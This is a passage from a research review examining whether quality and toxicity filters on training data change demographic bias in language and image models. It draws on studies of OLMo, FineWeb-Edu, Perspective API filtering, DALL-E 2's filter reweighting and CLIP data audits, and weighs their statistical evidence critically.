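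Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences from the data until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative, then measured again how strongly words were associated with each group. The probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its earlier value, and that of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arab people fell to 46%. Associations with "generosity" and "hospitality" rose by up to 12%.

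Selective removal can greatly change associations. But this filter targeted sentences that mentioned a group and judged it, and the researchers checked words they already knew to be negative, so large drops were almost guaranteed. A quality filter doesn't target such sentences, and neither this experiment nor the FineWeb word lists can show whether it responds to particular combinations of group and subject.

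### Whether word counts predict what a model assumes

A change in the corpus matters only if models pick it up. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of corpus and model for occupations. It studies OLMo 7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Dolma, the corpus the institute trained it on.

For each of 220 occupations, the researchers retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents that mentioned it and counted male and female words in the sentences where it appeared. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

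They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and let it continue. They used 23 prompts and four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, with 50 responses for each combination. This produced over 3 million texts, including those from two versions with post-training. They counted a text only if all its gendered words were of one gender.

Occupations that appeared mostly with men in the Dolma corpus also appeared mostly with men in the base model's output, and the correlation was strong for every type of prompt and every setting. The output was more skewed than the corpus, with the average occupation 35 percentage points from an even gender split, compared with 25 in Dolma. Women's share was lower in the output than in Dolma in almost every sector, by about 16 points in farming, fishing and forestry, but it was about 3 points higher in cleaning.

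Some of that apparent amplification may come from how gendered words are counted. For a sentence like "The carpenter waved to his mother", the corpus count includes one male word and one female word, although the carpenter is a man. Such sentences pull the corpus figures toward an even split. The rule for the model's output excludes texts with both male and female words, so it has no similar effect. The image captions that Seshadri and colleagues studied created a similar mismatch.

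Measuring distance from an even split also hides some stereotypes. Most occupations in Dolma lean heavily male, so healthcare support jobs, with a nearly neutral score of 0.01, lean more female than most other occupations in the corpus.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of biases, including those about race, religion, age and disability. It used two standard sets of paired sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. One pair describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. A model shows a stereotyped preference if it gives the sentence that fits the stereotype a higher probability, after adjustment for length.

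To compare these preferences with the training data, the researchers calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the group word *u* and the describing word *v*:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

P(u, v) reflects how often *v* occurs within 40 words of *u*. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and each additional point means they appear together twice as often. In the example, the researchers would subtract the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy". They then tested whether the model showed a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a larger difference in the corpus, holding word frequency and sentence length constant.

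They did this for OLMo 2 1B, using a sample of the web pages in its training data, and for Pythia 1B, an open model trained on the Pile. The correlation was absent before training. From step 2,000 onward it was significantly positive for both models and both sets of sentences, and it held for most types of bias. For OLMo 2, step 2,000 is about 0.1% of the way through pretraining. The model's perplexity on the last words of story passages was then around 700, compared with about 5 at the end, so it had picked up these associations before it could predict text well.

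This makes it plausible that a model would also learn whatever associations a filter leaves behind. But a statistically significant correlation can be weak. With roughly 2,000 sentence pairs, even a correlation of 0.05 would pass the usual significance test.

Both studies have a deeper problem. Almost any large collection of English text links nurses with women and carpenters with men, because most nurses are women and most carpenters are men. A model trained on one corpus would probably match the counts from another fairly well. The correlation shows that models absorb associations that are common in English, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show that filtering a corpus would change the associations they absorb. Yahia and colleagues could easily check this by swapping the corpora. If OLMo 2's preferences match the counts from the Pile as well as they match those from its own training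 data, the details of the corpus may not matter much.

### Where the link fails

Word counts seem to predict how occupations rank by share of female characters better than they predict the overall number of women. OLMo 7B's base model wrote about women less often than U.S. labor statistics would suggest. Gadhia and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model wrote about women more often than those statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked. The ranking of occupations was still conventional. Across the base model and its three post-trained versions, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, 0.23 times as high for an engineer and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

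The two models had different training data, and Olmo 3's developers filtered web pages with a quality classifier while Dolma's did not. The filter may explain the extra women, but the prompts also differed. Thaler and colleagues used unfinished statements about a worker, while Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model a first-person description that ended with the opening of a story. Gadhia and colleagues also did not count occupations in Olmo 3's pretraining data, so it is impossible to tell whether the corpus, the prompt or something else caused the reversal.

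Word counts explained model output even less well for the smaller datasets used in instruction tuning. In Olmo 3's tuning data, female words were 7.7% more common than male words overall, but mentions of the 15 occupations were more often male. Training on this data still multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.3, and Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the increase. Thaler and colleagues similarly found that women's share of the older model's output rose in most sectors, even though male words made up 61% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations in its tuning data.

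Counts may predict so little in tuning because a tuning example teaches a model how to respond as well as which words go together. Counts should predict more in pretraining, which is closer to pure word prediction. Even so, the contrast between OLMo 7B and Olmo 3 suggests that changing the prompt or model can shift the share of women more than a modest change in the corpus would.

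## Language models trained on filtered and unfiltered text compared

The third claim is that the changes filtering makes to training data carry over to the models trained on it. Testing this requires training at least two models that differ only in how their text was filtered. Several teams have done this, but most didn't measure demographic bias in their models.

Suppose a filter removes most pages by and about hotel cleaners. A model trained on the remaining text could differ from one trained on all of it in three ways:

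- It could predict cleaners' writing less accurately. Researchers measure this with perplexity or with its natural logarithm, called loss, which is an average over the text's tokens. Lower values of both mean better predictions.
- It could write more hostile things about cleaners. Researchers usually have the model continue thousands of prompts and score the results with a toxicity classifier.
- It could make different assumptions, for example by making more of the cleaners in its stories women, or by making fewer characters cleaners at all.

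None of these changes implies another. For example, a model could write politely about cleaners and predict their forum posts poorly without being any more likely than before to describe cleaners as women by default.

### Hostile output

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Some differed in the age or sources of their training text, and others only in how it was filtered. For most of the filtering tests, they started with the C4 dataset without its blocklist filter. Their quality filter was a Google classifier that favors text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity filter was Perspective API, and they tested C4's blocklist separately.

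They then gave each model prompts that mentioned a gender, race or religion, generated 50 continuations of each, and counted those that Perspective API rated at least 50% likely to be toxic. They also used prompts from ordinary web text, with 25 continuations of each.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxic continuations of prompts about gender, race and religion | Nontoxic web prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
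|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity experiment** | | | |
| None | 100% | 3.9% ± 0.7 | 41.8% |
| Perspective API, cutoff 0.9 | 95% | 3.1% ± 0.6 | 40.3% |
| Perspective API, cutoff 0.5 | 76% | 1.8% ± 0.4 | 30.0% |
| Perspective API, cutoff 0.3 | 61% | 1.2% ± 0.3 | 19.8% |
| Blocklist | 79% | 2.3% ± 0.5 | 31.8% |
| **Quality experiment** | | | |
| None | 100% | 3.4% ± 0.6 | 41.8% |
| Quality classifier, loosest cutoff | 91% | 3.8% ± 0.7 | 46.0% |
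| Quality classifier, second cutoff | 84% | 4.2% ± 0.6 | 44.0% |
| Quality classifier, third cutoff | 73% | 4.3% ± 0.7 | 44.8% |
| Quality classifier, strictest cutoff | 46% | 4.0% ± 0.8 | 44.7% |
| Reversed, removing the *best* text | 73% | 4.1% ± 0.6 | 44.3% |

Stricter toxicity filtering of the training data produced models with steadily less hostile output. The strictest cutoff reduced toxic continuations about gender, race and religion by more than two-thirds. The same filter roughly halved such continuations in models trained on the Pile.

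However, the filtered models were worse at recognizing abuse. Longpre and colleagues trained each model further to detect hate speech, then tested it on new examples. On the hardest test, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the score fell from 84.2 without a filter to 75.6 with the strictest one. The best-scoring model was trained on C4 with the *least* toxic 8% removed.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that quality filtering makes language models generate substantially more toxic text. A plausible reason is that highly toxic documents in their data had higher quality scores than other documents, partly because books contain both well-edited prose and a lot of swearing and sex.

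But the evidence for an increase is weaker than it looks. The paper reports what appears to be the same unfiltered baseline as 3.9% in the toxicity experiment and 3.4% in the quality experiment, a gap about as large as the supposed increase. The quality-filtered models, at 3.8% to 4.3%, hardly differ from the 3.9% baseline. Even compared with 3.4%, the largest increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the measurements are independent.

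The baseline also affects the headline result, a single score that combines Longpre and colleagues' results for these prompts with those for toxic and nontoxic web prompts. The score rises by 7% to 11% with quality filtering. It appears to be the average of the three percentage changes, so much of the rise comes from the noisy result for gender, race and religion. With 3.9% as the baseline, the rise would be about 3% to 6%.

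Removing the highest-quality text raised toxicity about as much as removing the lowest-quality text, which would be surprising if low-quality text had been keeping toxicity down. An unusually low baseline would explain both increases. Quality filtering may still have a small effect, because the increase on nontoxic web prompts, from 41.8% to between 44% and 46%, doesn't depend on which baseline is used, but this is uncertain with only one model for each setting.

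These filters were also mild by current standards. The strictest quality cutoff kept 46% of C4, while FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the most heavily filtered data trained on each remaining page about twice as often as the unfiltered one. This repetition could also have affected its output.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on versions filtered with Perspective API, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. With the strictest filter, the share of nontoxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 17%. Perspective API measures toxicity imperfectly, and the team checked its scores against human ratings.

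Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But after strong detoxification, they found that most of the continuations Perspective API rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. In the strictest model's output, 30% of the flagged continuations contained the word "gay". Comparing models by Perspective API scores alone could therefore count mentions of a group as hostility toward it.

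The same problem affected a comparison of dialects. The researchers used tweets in AAL and in white-aligned English as prompts.

| Measure of toxicity | Unfiltered, AAL prompts | Unfiltered, white-aligned prompts | Strictest filter, AAL prompts | Strictest filter, white-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: at least one toxic continuation | 72% | 59% | 22% | 14% |
| Human raters: average toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

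By the software's scores, filtering narrowed the gap between dialects from 13 points to 8 but raised the ratio between them from 1.2 to 1.6. The human ratings showed no clear gap before or after filtering, but they covered only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. On this evidence, toxicity filtering made output less hostile for both dialects.

### Keeping toxic text on purpose

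A more recent paper, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), questions whether minimizing a base model's toxicity is the right goal. It describes models trained with different amounts of toxic text, from none to 20%. As expected, more toxic text made the models more toxic before any detoxification. With 10% toxic text, scores on two toxicity tests rose from 41.4 to 49.5 and from 31.2 to 46.1.

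The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, either with a prompt or by steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it generates text. Both methods worked better on the model whose training data included toxic text than on the model trained on clean text. With prompting, the first model's toxicity scores fell to 29.1 and 24.8, below those of the clean model without prompting. Its loss was 2.62, compared with 2.60 for the clean model, so the toxic text did little harm to general prediction.

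One possible explanation is that a model can avoid abuse more easily if it has learned to recognize it. Longpre and colleagues' detection results are consistent with this. Welbl and colleagues also found that a toxicity detector built on the internal activity of their most strictly filtered model was somewhat less accurate than one built on the unfiltered model (F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.78).

This weakens the case for removing all toxic text, but it is only indirectly relevant to low-status text because the experiment added text chosen for being toxic. A cleaner's account of her working day, for instance, contains little abuse for a model to learn from, so any reason to keep it would have to be different.

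### Accuracy on text about and by particular groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414). Toxicity filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), yet filtering raised the loss most for this group.

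This is some of the best evidence that a model learns a filter's uneven treatment of demographic groups. The test sentences were encyclopedic and in standard English, so neither dialect nor swearing can explain the result. The gap for actors appeared only after filtering, which is consistent with the finding that harm filters remove more mentions of women than of men.

The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on AAL tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, so its perplexity was already about twice as high for AAL. Filtering widened this gap between dialects by raising the loss more for AAL.

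The cutoffs in this experiment were unusually strict. According to Longpre and colleagues, Perspective API's documentation recommends removing text that scores above a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.9, but Welbl and colleagues used 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The model trained on text filtered at 0.05 was worse overall, with about the same loss on C4 as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would have shown how much of the uneven damage came from having less text.

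Tweets in AAL and white-aligned English can also differ in subject. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, avoided this problem by using pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each variety. They tried to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic after pretraining. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for the AAL versions as for the white-aligned ones. Under the strongest setting of one method, which uses a second model to steer word choice, it was almost 400 times as high.

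That extreme figure is weak evidence about pretraining filters, because steering a finished model is a different and often harsher intervention. Of the four methods, the one most similar to filtering was further training on comments that people had labeled nontoxic. It was the only method whose output raters did not find less fluent than the original model's. Even so, the resulting model tended to change the subject when a prompt was in AAL.

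Xu and colleagues blame the labels that all four methods relied on. Raters unfamiliar with AAL often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minority groups. A model trained to avoid text marked as toxic therefore also learns to avoid AAL and mentions of those groups. Pretraining filters trained on similar labels have the same weakness.

These studies concern toxicity filters. The best evidence on a recent quality filter comes from Penedo and colleagues, who compared two models with the same design, 1.71 billion parameters and the same amount of training. One was trained on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu. The team measured the models' perplexity on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources.

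The FineWeb model predicted general web text better, along with text from:

- Twitter AAE, a set of tweets collected for research on AAL;
- Reddit;
- 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts;
- Gab, a social network popular with the far right;
- the "manosphere", a group of forums about men, many of them hostile to women.

The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code.

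These results support the claim that a quality filter makes a model worse at predicting informal text, including the kind in which AAL usually appears. They don't show that the filter affects AAL more than other informal text, because Paloma's Twitter set also includes tweets classified as white-aligned English, and the reported average covers both dialects. A model trained mostly on educational pages would probably be worse at predicting tweets in either dialect.

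The results also make it hard to treat lower perplexity as good in itself. The text that helped the FineWeb model predict tweets may have come from different pages than the text that helped it predict Gab posts, but the educational filter removed both. Someone who wants a model to understand AAL would welcome better prediction of the tweets. Better prediction of Gab posts could help a moderator detect abuse, but it might also make a base model more likely to write abuse.

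### Why loss can't measure default output

Loss measures how well a model predicts text written by others. It can fail to reveal a very large change in what the model itself writes about, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters that screen a model's output.

Suppose a screening program lets each text through with a probability of at least ε. The screened system then produces a text *x* with probability

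p′(x) = p(x) × a(x) / Z

where p(x) is the original model's probability, a(x) is the chance that the program lets *x* through, and Z is the share of all texts that get through. Because a(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, p′(x) can't be less than ε × p(x). For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by no more than −ln(ε)/n.

This limit is very small for long texts. A program that blocked 99 out of 100 texts about female actors would almost eliminate such texts from the output, but it would raise the per-token loss on a 100-token text about a female actor by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046. Most researchers would consider that a minor change.

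The same arithmetic applies to pretraining filters. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduced the share of documents labeled AAL by a factor of about 30. Suppose the only effect on a model were to make its prior probability for AAL 30 times lower, and it could still continue an AAL text as well as before once it had identified one. Its average loss per token would rise by ln(30)/500, or about 0.007, on a 500-token AAL page and by about 0.17 on a 20-token tweet.

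A large gap in loss on long texts thus suggests that a model has lost some command of a dialect or subject, not just learned that it is rare. A small gap does not show whether the model still writes about the group at all. Welbl and colleagues similarly warn that small gaps in loss do not imply low bias.

### Default associations

Most of these experiments can't test the part of the argument about gender and occupation. If a model made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, its text would contain nothing toxic for Perspective API to flag, and its loss could still be very low. Audits such as Stranisci and Hardmeier's, or the 2026 one by Stranisci and colleagues, measured what filters removed or flagged without training new models.

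The most direct test of associations is a November 2026 comparison by Yahia and colleagues. They compared models' preferences with word counts and also tested 25 models from DataDecide, an open collection of models trained on different data. Each of the 25 has about 1 billion parameters. One group of training sets varies the use of DCLM's quality classifier, and another consists of different corpora. The researchers scored the final version of each model on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, separately for each type of bias.

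This design suits the third claim well because it compares a model's preference for stereotyped sentences under different filters. The main difficulty is telling a real effect from chance, because the comparison used only one training run for each dataset. Yahia and colleagues also scored ten copies of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seeds, which roughly shows how much scores vary by chance. A difference between filters should be clearly larger than the differences among those copies to count as a real effect.

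Some types of bias also have few test sentences. If a model scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 60% of 150 pairs, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same pairs reduces the error, but with 25 models and many types of bias, some large differences will appear by chance.

Even a reliable difference on these tests would not show how filtering affects what a model writes when the prompt doesn't mention a group. The tests make the model choose between two sentences that already mention one. When a user asks for a story about a hotel worker, the model has to decide both whether the worker is a cleaner or a manager and whether the worker is a woman.

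No published experiment appears to have compared the default output of language models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered for quality. Many teams have trained suitable models but tested only their skills. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026), for example, compared German models trained on randomly chosen web text with models trained on a strictly filtered 5% of the same collection. It tested their knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, and acknowledges that it didn't check for stereotypes, demographic bias or toxic output.

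Strict filtering left so little text that the researchers trained some of their models on it for more than seven passes. They suggest that repeating educational text, which can contain social biases too, might amplify those biases. This is plausible, but a test would need to separate the effect of repetition from that of filtering, for example by also repeating a random sample of the same size.

The German team and Penedo and colleagues have both released their models, so the missing test would not require new pretraining. A researcher could give the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models the unfinished sentences about workers that Thaler and colleagues used, plus others that don't specify an occupation. The test should record how often a character is a cleaner separately from how often a cleaner is a woman, because a filter can change the first without changing the second.

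A difference in stereotyping between two small models would still need checking in larger ones, because it could reverse. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports such a reversal in accuracy between models trained on FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb, using tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The FineWeb-Edu model was 5.0 points more accurate at 240 million parameters but 4.4 points less accurate at 1 billion. The tests did not measure bias, and the two corpora differ in more than the educational filter.

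## What experiments with image models show

The comparison of default output is missing for language models, but OpenAI described a close counterpart for image generators in 2022. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, then draws a new picture to match a written prompt. A prompt such as "a ceo" doesn't specify gender, so the person in the picture is the model's default output.

### The filters for DALL-E 2

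DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company first removed violent and sexual pictures so that the model would not learn to draw them. It trained a classifier for each category, starting with a few hundred examples and adding labels for pictures the classifier got wrong. It set the cutoffs to catch nearly all the harmful pictures, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

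To check the filters, OpenAI trained GLIDE, an earlier image generator, twice with identical settings, once on the unfiltered pictures and once on the filtered ones. The filtered model drew less explicit content, as intended, but also sometimes drew more men and fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew men more often than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

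OpenAI suggests two causes. The web may show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Its researchers then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and "man" by 6%. The filters used only the images, so the captions gave a separate measure of whose images they removed.

This comparison has the right baseline for the third claim. Its main weakness is that OpenAI published no count of the CEO pictures. The caption figures also seem too small to explain such a large change. If women appeared in 30% of the original CEO pictures, and the filters kept 86% of those and 94% of the pictures of male CEOs, women's share would fall only to 28%.

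The difference has several possible explanations. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of pictures of women in business settings, which overall counts of "woman" and "man" can't show. The model may have exaggerated a small change in its data. Image generators commonly use guidance, a technique that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. This could turn a moderate lean toward men into a near-total one. OpenAI may also have looked at too few pictures to estimate the change well.

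### Undoing the shift with weights

OpenAI corrected the shift without putting any of the removed pictures back. The method has four steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. Turn that probability into a weight for each picture *x* in the filtered dataset, using the formula below.
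4. Train the generator on the filtered dataset, multiplying each picture's loss by its weight, which has much the same effect as repeating the picture that many times.

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8, for example, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Counting each dog twice restores the balance. If the classifier could tell only cats from dogs, the formula would likewise give each dog twice the weight of each cat (1.5 versus 0.75).

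Reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every picture in the filtered dataset is also in the unfiltered one, so a classifier that had learned exactly which pictures the filter removes would give all the remaining pictures the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognize only broad categories, so harmless pictures that resembled the removed ones received extra weight.

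OpenAI trained its filtered model further with these weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples. In the weighted captions, "woman" was 1% less frequent than before filtering and "man" was 1% more frequent. (The company lists the two figures in an inconsistent order, but this is the most likely reading.) The gap between the two changes shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

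The weights could only return the model to the unfiltered baseline, where it still drew more male than female CEOs. No weight can restore a kind of picture that a filter has completely removed. For the next version, OpenAI loosened the filters. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

OpenAI also changed how the finished DALL-E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that after this change, users were 12 times as likely to say that its pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, so pictures from the public product are poor evidence of the filters' effects.

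### Later evidence on training data and output

Later experiments support the idea that the makeup of training data affects what image models draw, although few measure demographics. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compares filtered and unfiltered models that started from the same weights and were trained on their data in the same order. In some comparisons but not others, filtering had the side effect of making the models draw older or more stylized people for prompts about a mother or a woman.

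Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained versions of one image generator on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, then asked each version for 10,000 pictures, mostly with prompts designed to produce unsafe ones. The rate of unsafe output depended on the proportion of unsafe training pictures rather than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when the dataset had 8 million pictures and 26.2% when it had 1 million.

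If the same holds for social groups, a filter's effect on a group depends on how much of the text about that group it removes, relative to other text. A filter could remove millions of pages about cleaners without changing a model's default output if it removed other pages at the same rate. But Friedrich and colleagues also found that frequency did not reliably predict the size of an effect. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in one dataset but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe output. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the generated pictures were unsafe whatever the training data, so this experiment provides little evidence about default output.

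Two larger studies compared existing models instead of training new ones. One of them, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), used software to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in a public image dataset. How often women and men appeared with particular words in captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on the dataset. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and labeling the pictures avoids this problem. But the result is still a correlation within one dataset, so it has the same weakness as the word-count studies of text.

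Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 models that match pictures with captions. The choice of training dataset predicted the scores better than a model's size or design, and models trained on data selected by a neural network scored highest. This is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears, because the main regression combines tests on race, gender and age with tests such as whether a model associates flowers with pleasant words more than it does insects. A better model could score as more "biased" just because it had learned these ordinary associations more accurately. The comparison dataset had also replaced people's names with a generic word, which may have lowered the scores of models trained on it.

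### Whom the CLIP filter leaves out

Quality filters for image data usually rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its picture. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited CLIP filtering on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public project for comparing ways of selecting image data. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, as DataComp's developers had done, and compared how often data about different demographic groups passed the filter.

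Among 11,000 pictures in which face-recognition software found exactly one face, those labeled male outnumbered those labeled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterward. The share labeled female fell from about 41% to 38%. A second labeling method showed a smaller difference: 25% of pictures of women passed the filter, compared with 28% of pictures of men. Pictures of girls and young women passed more often than those of boys and young men, but pictures of older women passed less often than those of older men.

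Pictures labeled Black passed the filter most often, followed by those labeled Latino, white and Asian, so the filter didn't simply favor the majority. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other common language.

Hong and colleagues also found that a word's effect on whether a caption passed the filter could depend on the gender mentioned with it. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often with words for men, while those containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often with words for women. A filter with this pattern could change the odds ratio and strengthen stereotypes. But the researchers selected the words with the widest gaps, and some words needed to appear in only 100 captions to qualify. If half of those captions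 mentioned women and half men, chance alone could produce a gap of 20 percentage points. Chance may explain why "Texas" and "comfortable" are also on the list of words that passed more often with men.

In the audit, captions that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious jobs were slightly less likely to pass the filter, the opposite of what Lucy and colleagues found for web pages. Hong and colleagues consider the relationship too weak to interpret. One possible reason for the lower pass rate is that a picture of a chef or a bricklayer shows the job more clearly than a picture of an analyst does, so its caption matches better.

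*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines another common filter, a program that scores how attractive a picture is. Developers used it to select training data for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Pictures were more likely to receive a high score if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. As with text, whether filtering reduces the number of women depends on the filter. Neither audit included training a model on the data its filter kept.

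### English-only captions and poorer homes

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether filtering out non-English captions affects how well a model recognizes things in poor people's homes. They trained models to match pictures with captions, using three datasets: English captions only, captions from around the world, and the worldwide captions translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and they trained three models per dataset to measure chance variation.

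One of the tests used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 63 countries, labeled with each household's monthly income. The table gives the models' accuracy on this and three other tests.

| Test | English captions only | Worldwide captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
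| ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only models recognized 29.9% of objects from households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest group. Training on the translated worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4. Most of the gap has other causes, but filtering for English still widened it, even though the filter did not use income. A photo of a family's stove in rural Africa is more likely to have a caption in another language, so an English filter is more likely to remove it. The standard tests would not have revealed this harm, because the English-only models scored higher on them.

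The order of training also mattered. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data could match the English-only models on ImageNet while still recognizing more landmarks. Models that started with English data did not fully catch up after further training on worldwide data.

The team repeated the main comparison after a quality filter had removed about 60% of the data, and the worldwide version still did better on household objects. But both versions went through the filter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) isolated it in a follow-up, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained models on three sets of 5 billion English pairs, one selected by CLIP, one by another classifier and one at random. The CLIP-selected data gave the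 best results on standard Western tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on tests of cultural diversity. Since the sets were the same size, a shortage of data can't explain their lower scores.

Leaving out the quality filter did not remove gender bias, however. Wang and colleagues tested models trained on data without quality filtering by having them label random pictures "male" or "female", and the models chose "male" about 85% of the time. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not reduce this bias or weaken gendered choices between labels such as "housekeeper" and "homeowner".

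### How far the results apply to text

If text filters amplify bias, they would also do it by keeping a larger share of some groups' data than of others'. OpenAI's experiment makes it plausible that this can change a model's default output, even when the filter removes only 5% of the data. Text quality filters often remove more than half of the pages that reach them, so they could have much larger effects.

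But text filters differ from DALL-E 2's, and some might shift a model's output in the opposite direction. DALL-E 2's filters made "woman" about 9% rarer relative to "man". By Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, C4's blocklist made mentions of Western women about 2% rarer relative to mentions of Western men, while the OpenWebText quality classifier made them about 21% more common. If a language model responded as GLIDE did, that classifier would lead it to write about women more often.

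Image generators and language models also differ in how much evidence they have about each concept. An image generator learns what a CEO looks like from pictures with fitting captions. A language model can learn about CEOs from news reports, biographies, novels and articles about the shortage of women in the job, and a filter is unlikely to remove all of these in the same way. It might therefore take a more uneven filter to change a language model's assumptions about a common occupation than to change an image generator's. A less uneven filter could be enough for an occupation that few pages mention.

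Image and language models also differ in their outputs. Pouget and colleagues measured recognition accuracy, which is closer to a language model's losses on dialect and informal text than to its default output. In default output, a realistic picture of a CEO usually has to show someone who looks like a man or a woman, so even a slight preference becomes visible, whereas a language model can write "the CEO" for several paragraphs without indicating gender. It has to indicate gender more often in stories, where characters usually have names and pronouns, so a test of text filters would be most likely to find a similar effect there.

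## Whether later training removes or overrides the effect

Almost everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained assistant, so a filter's effect on a base model matters to users only if it survives post-training. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train base models on filtered and unfiltered text, give them identical post-training and compare the resulting assistants. No published study appears to have done so.

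Yahia and colleagues come closest to testing whether later training removes the effect, but they compared filters only in base models. Keeping the top 10% of pages by a DCLM-style classifier raised the stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Scores for smaller models that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 3.9 points. The other studies follow a model through post-training or examine finished assistants, but none varies the pretraining filter.

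### Gender in Olmo 3's stories

Gadhia and colleagues compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the base model and the model after each of three later training stages (instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning). Each version wrote stories about invented workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. In one setting the prompt stated the worker's gender, and in the other the model had to choose it. Each setting produced 9,600 stories.

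Some stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so the researchers used another language model to label each main character as male, female or neither. They checked this model on the stories with a stated gender, where it gave the right label 90.5% of the time and the opposite gender 5.5% of the time.

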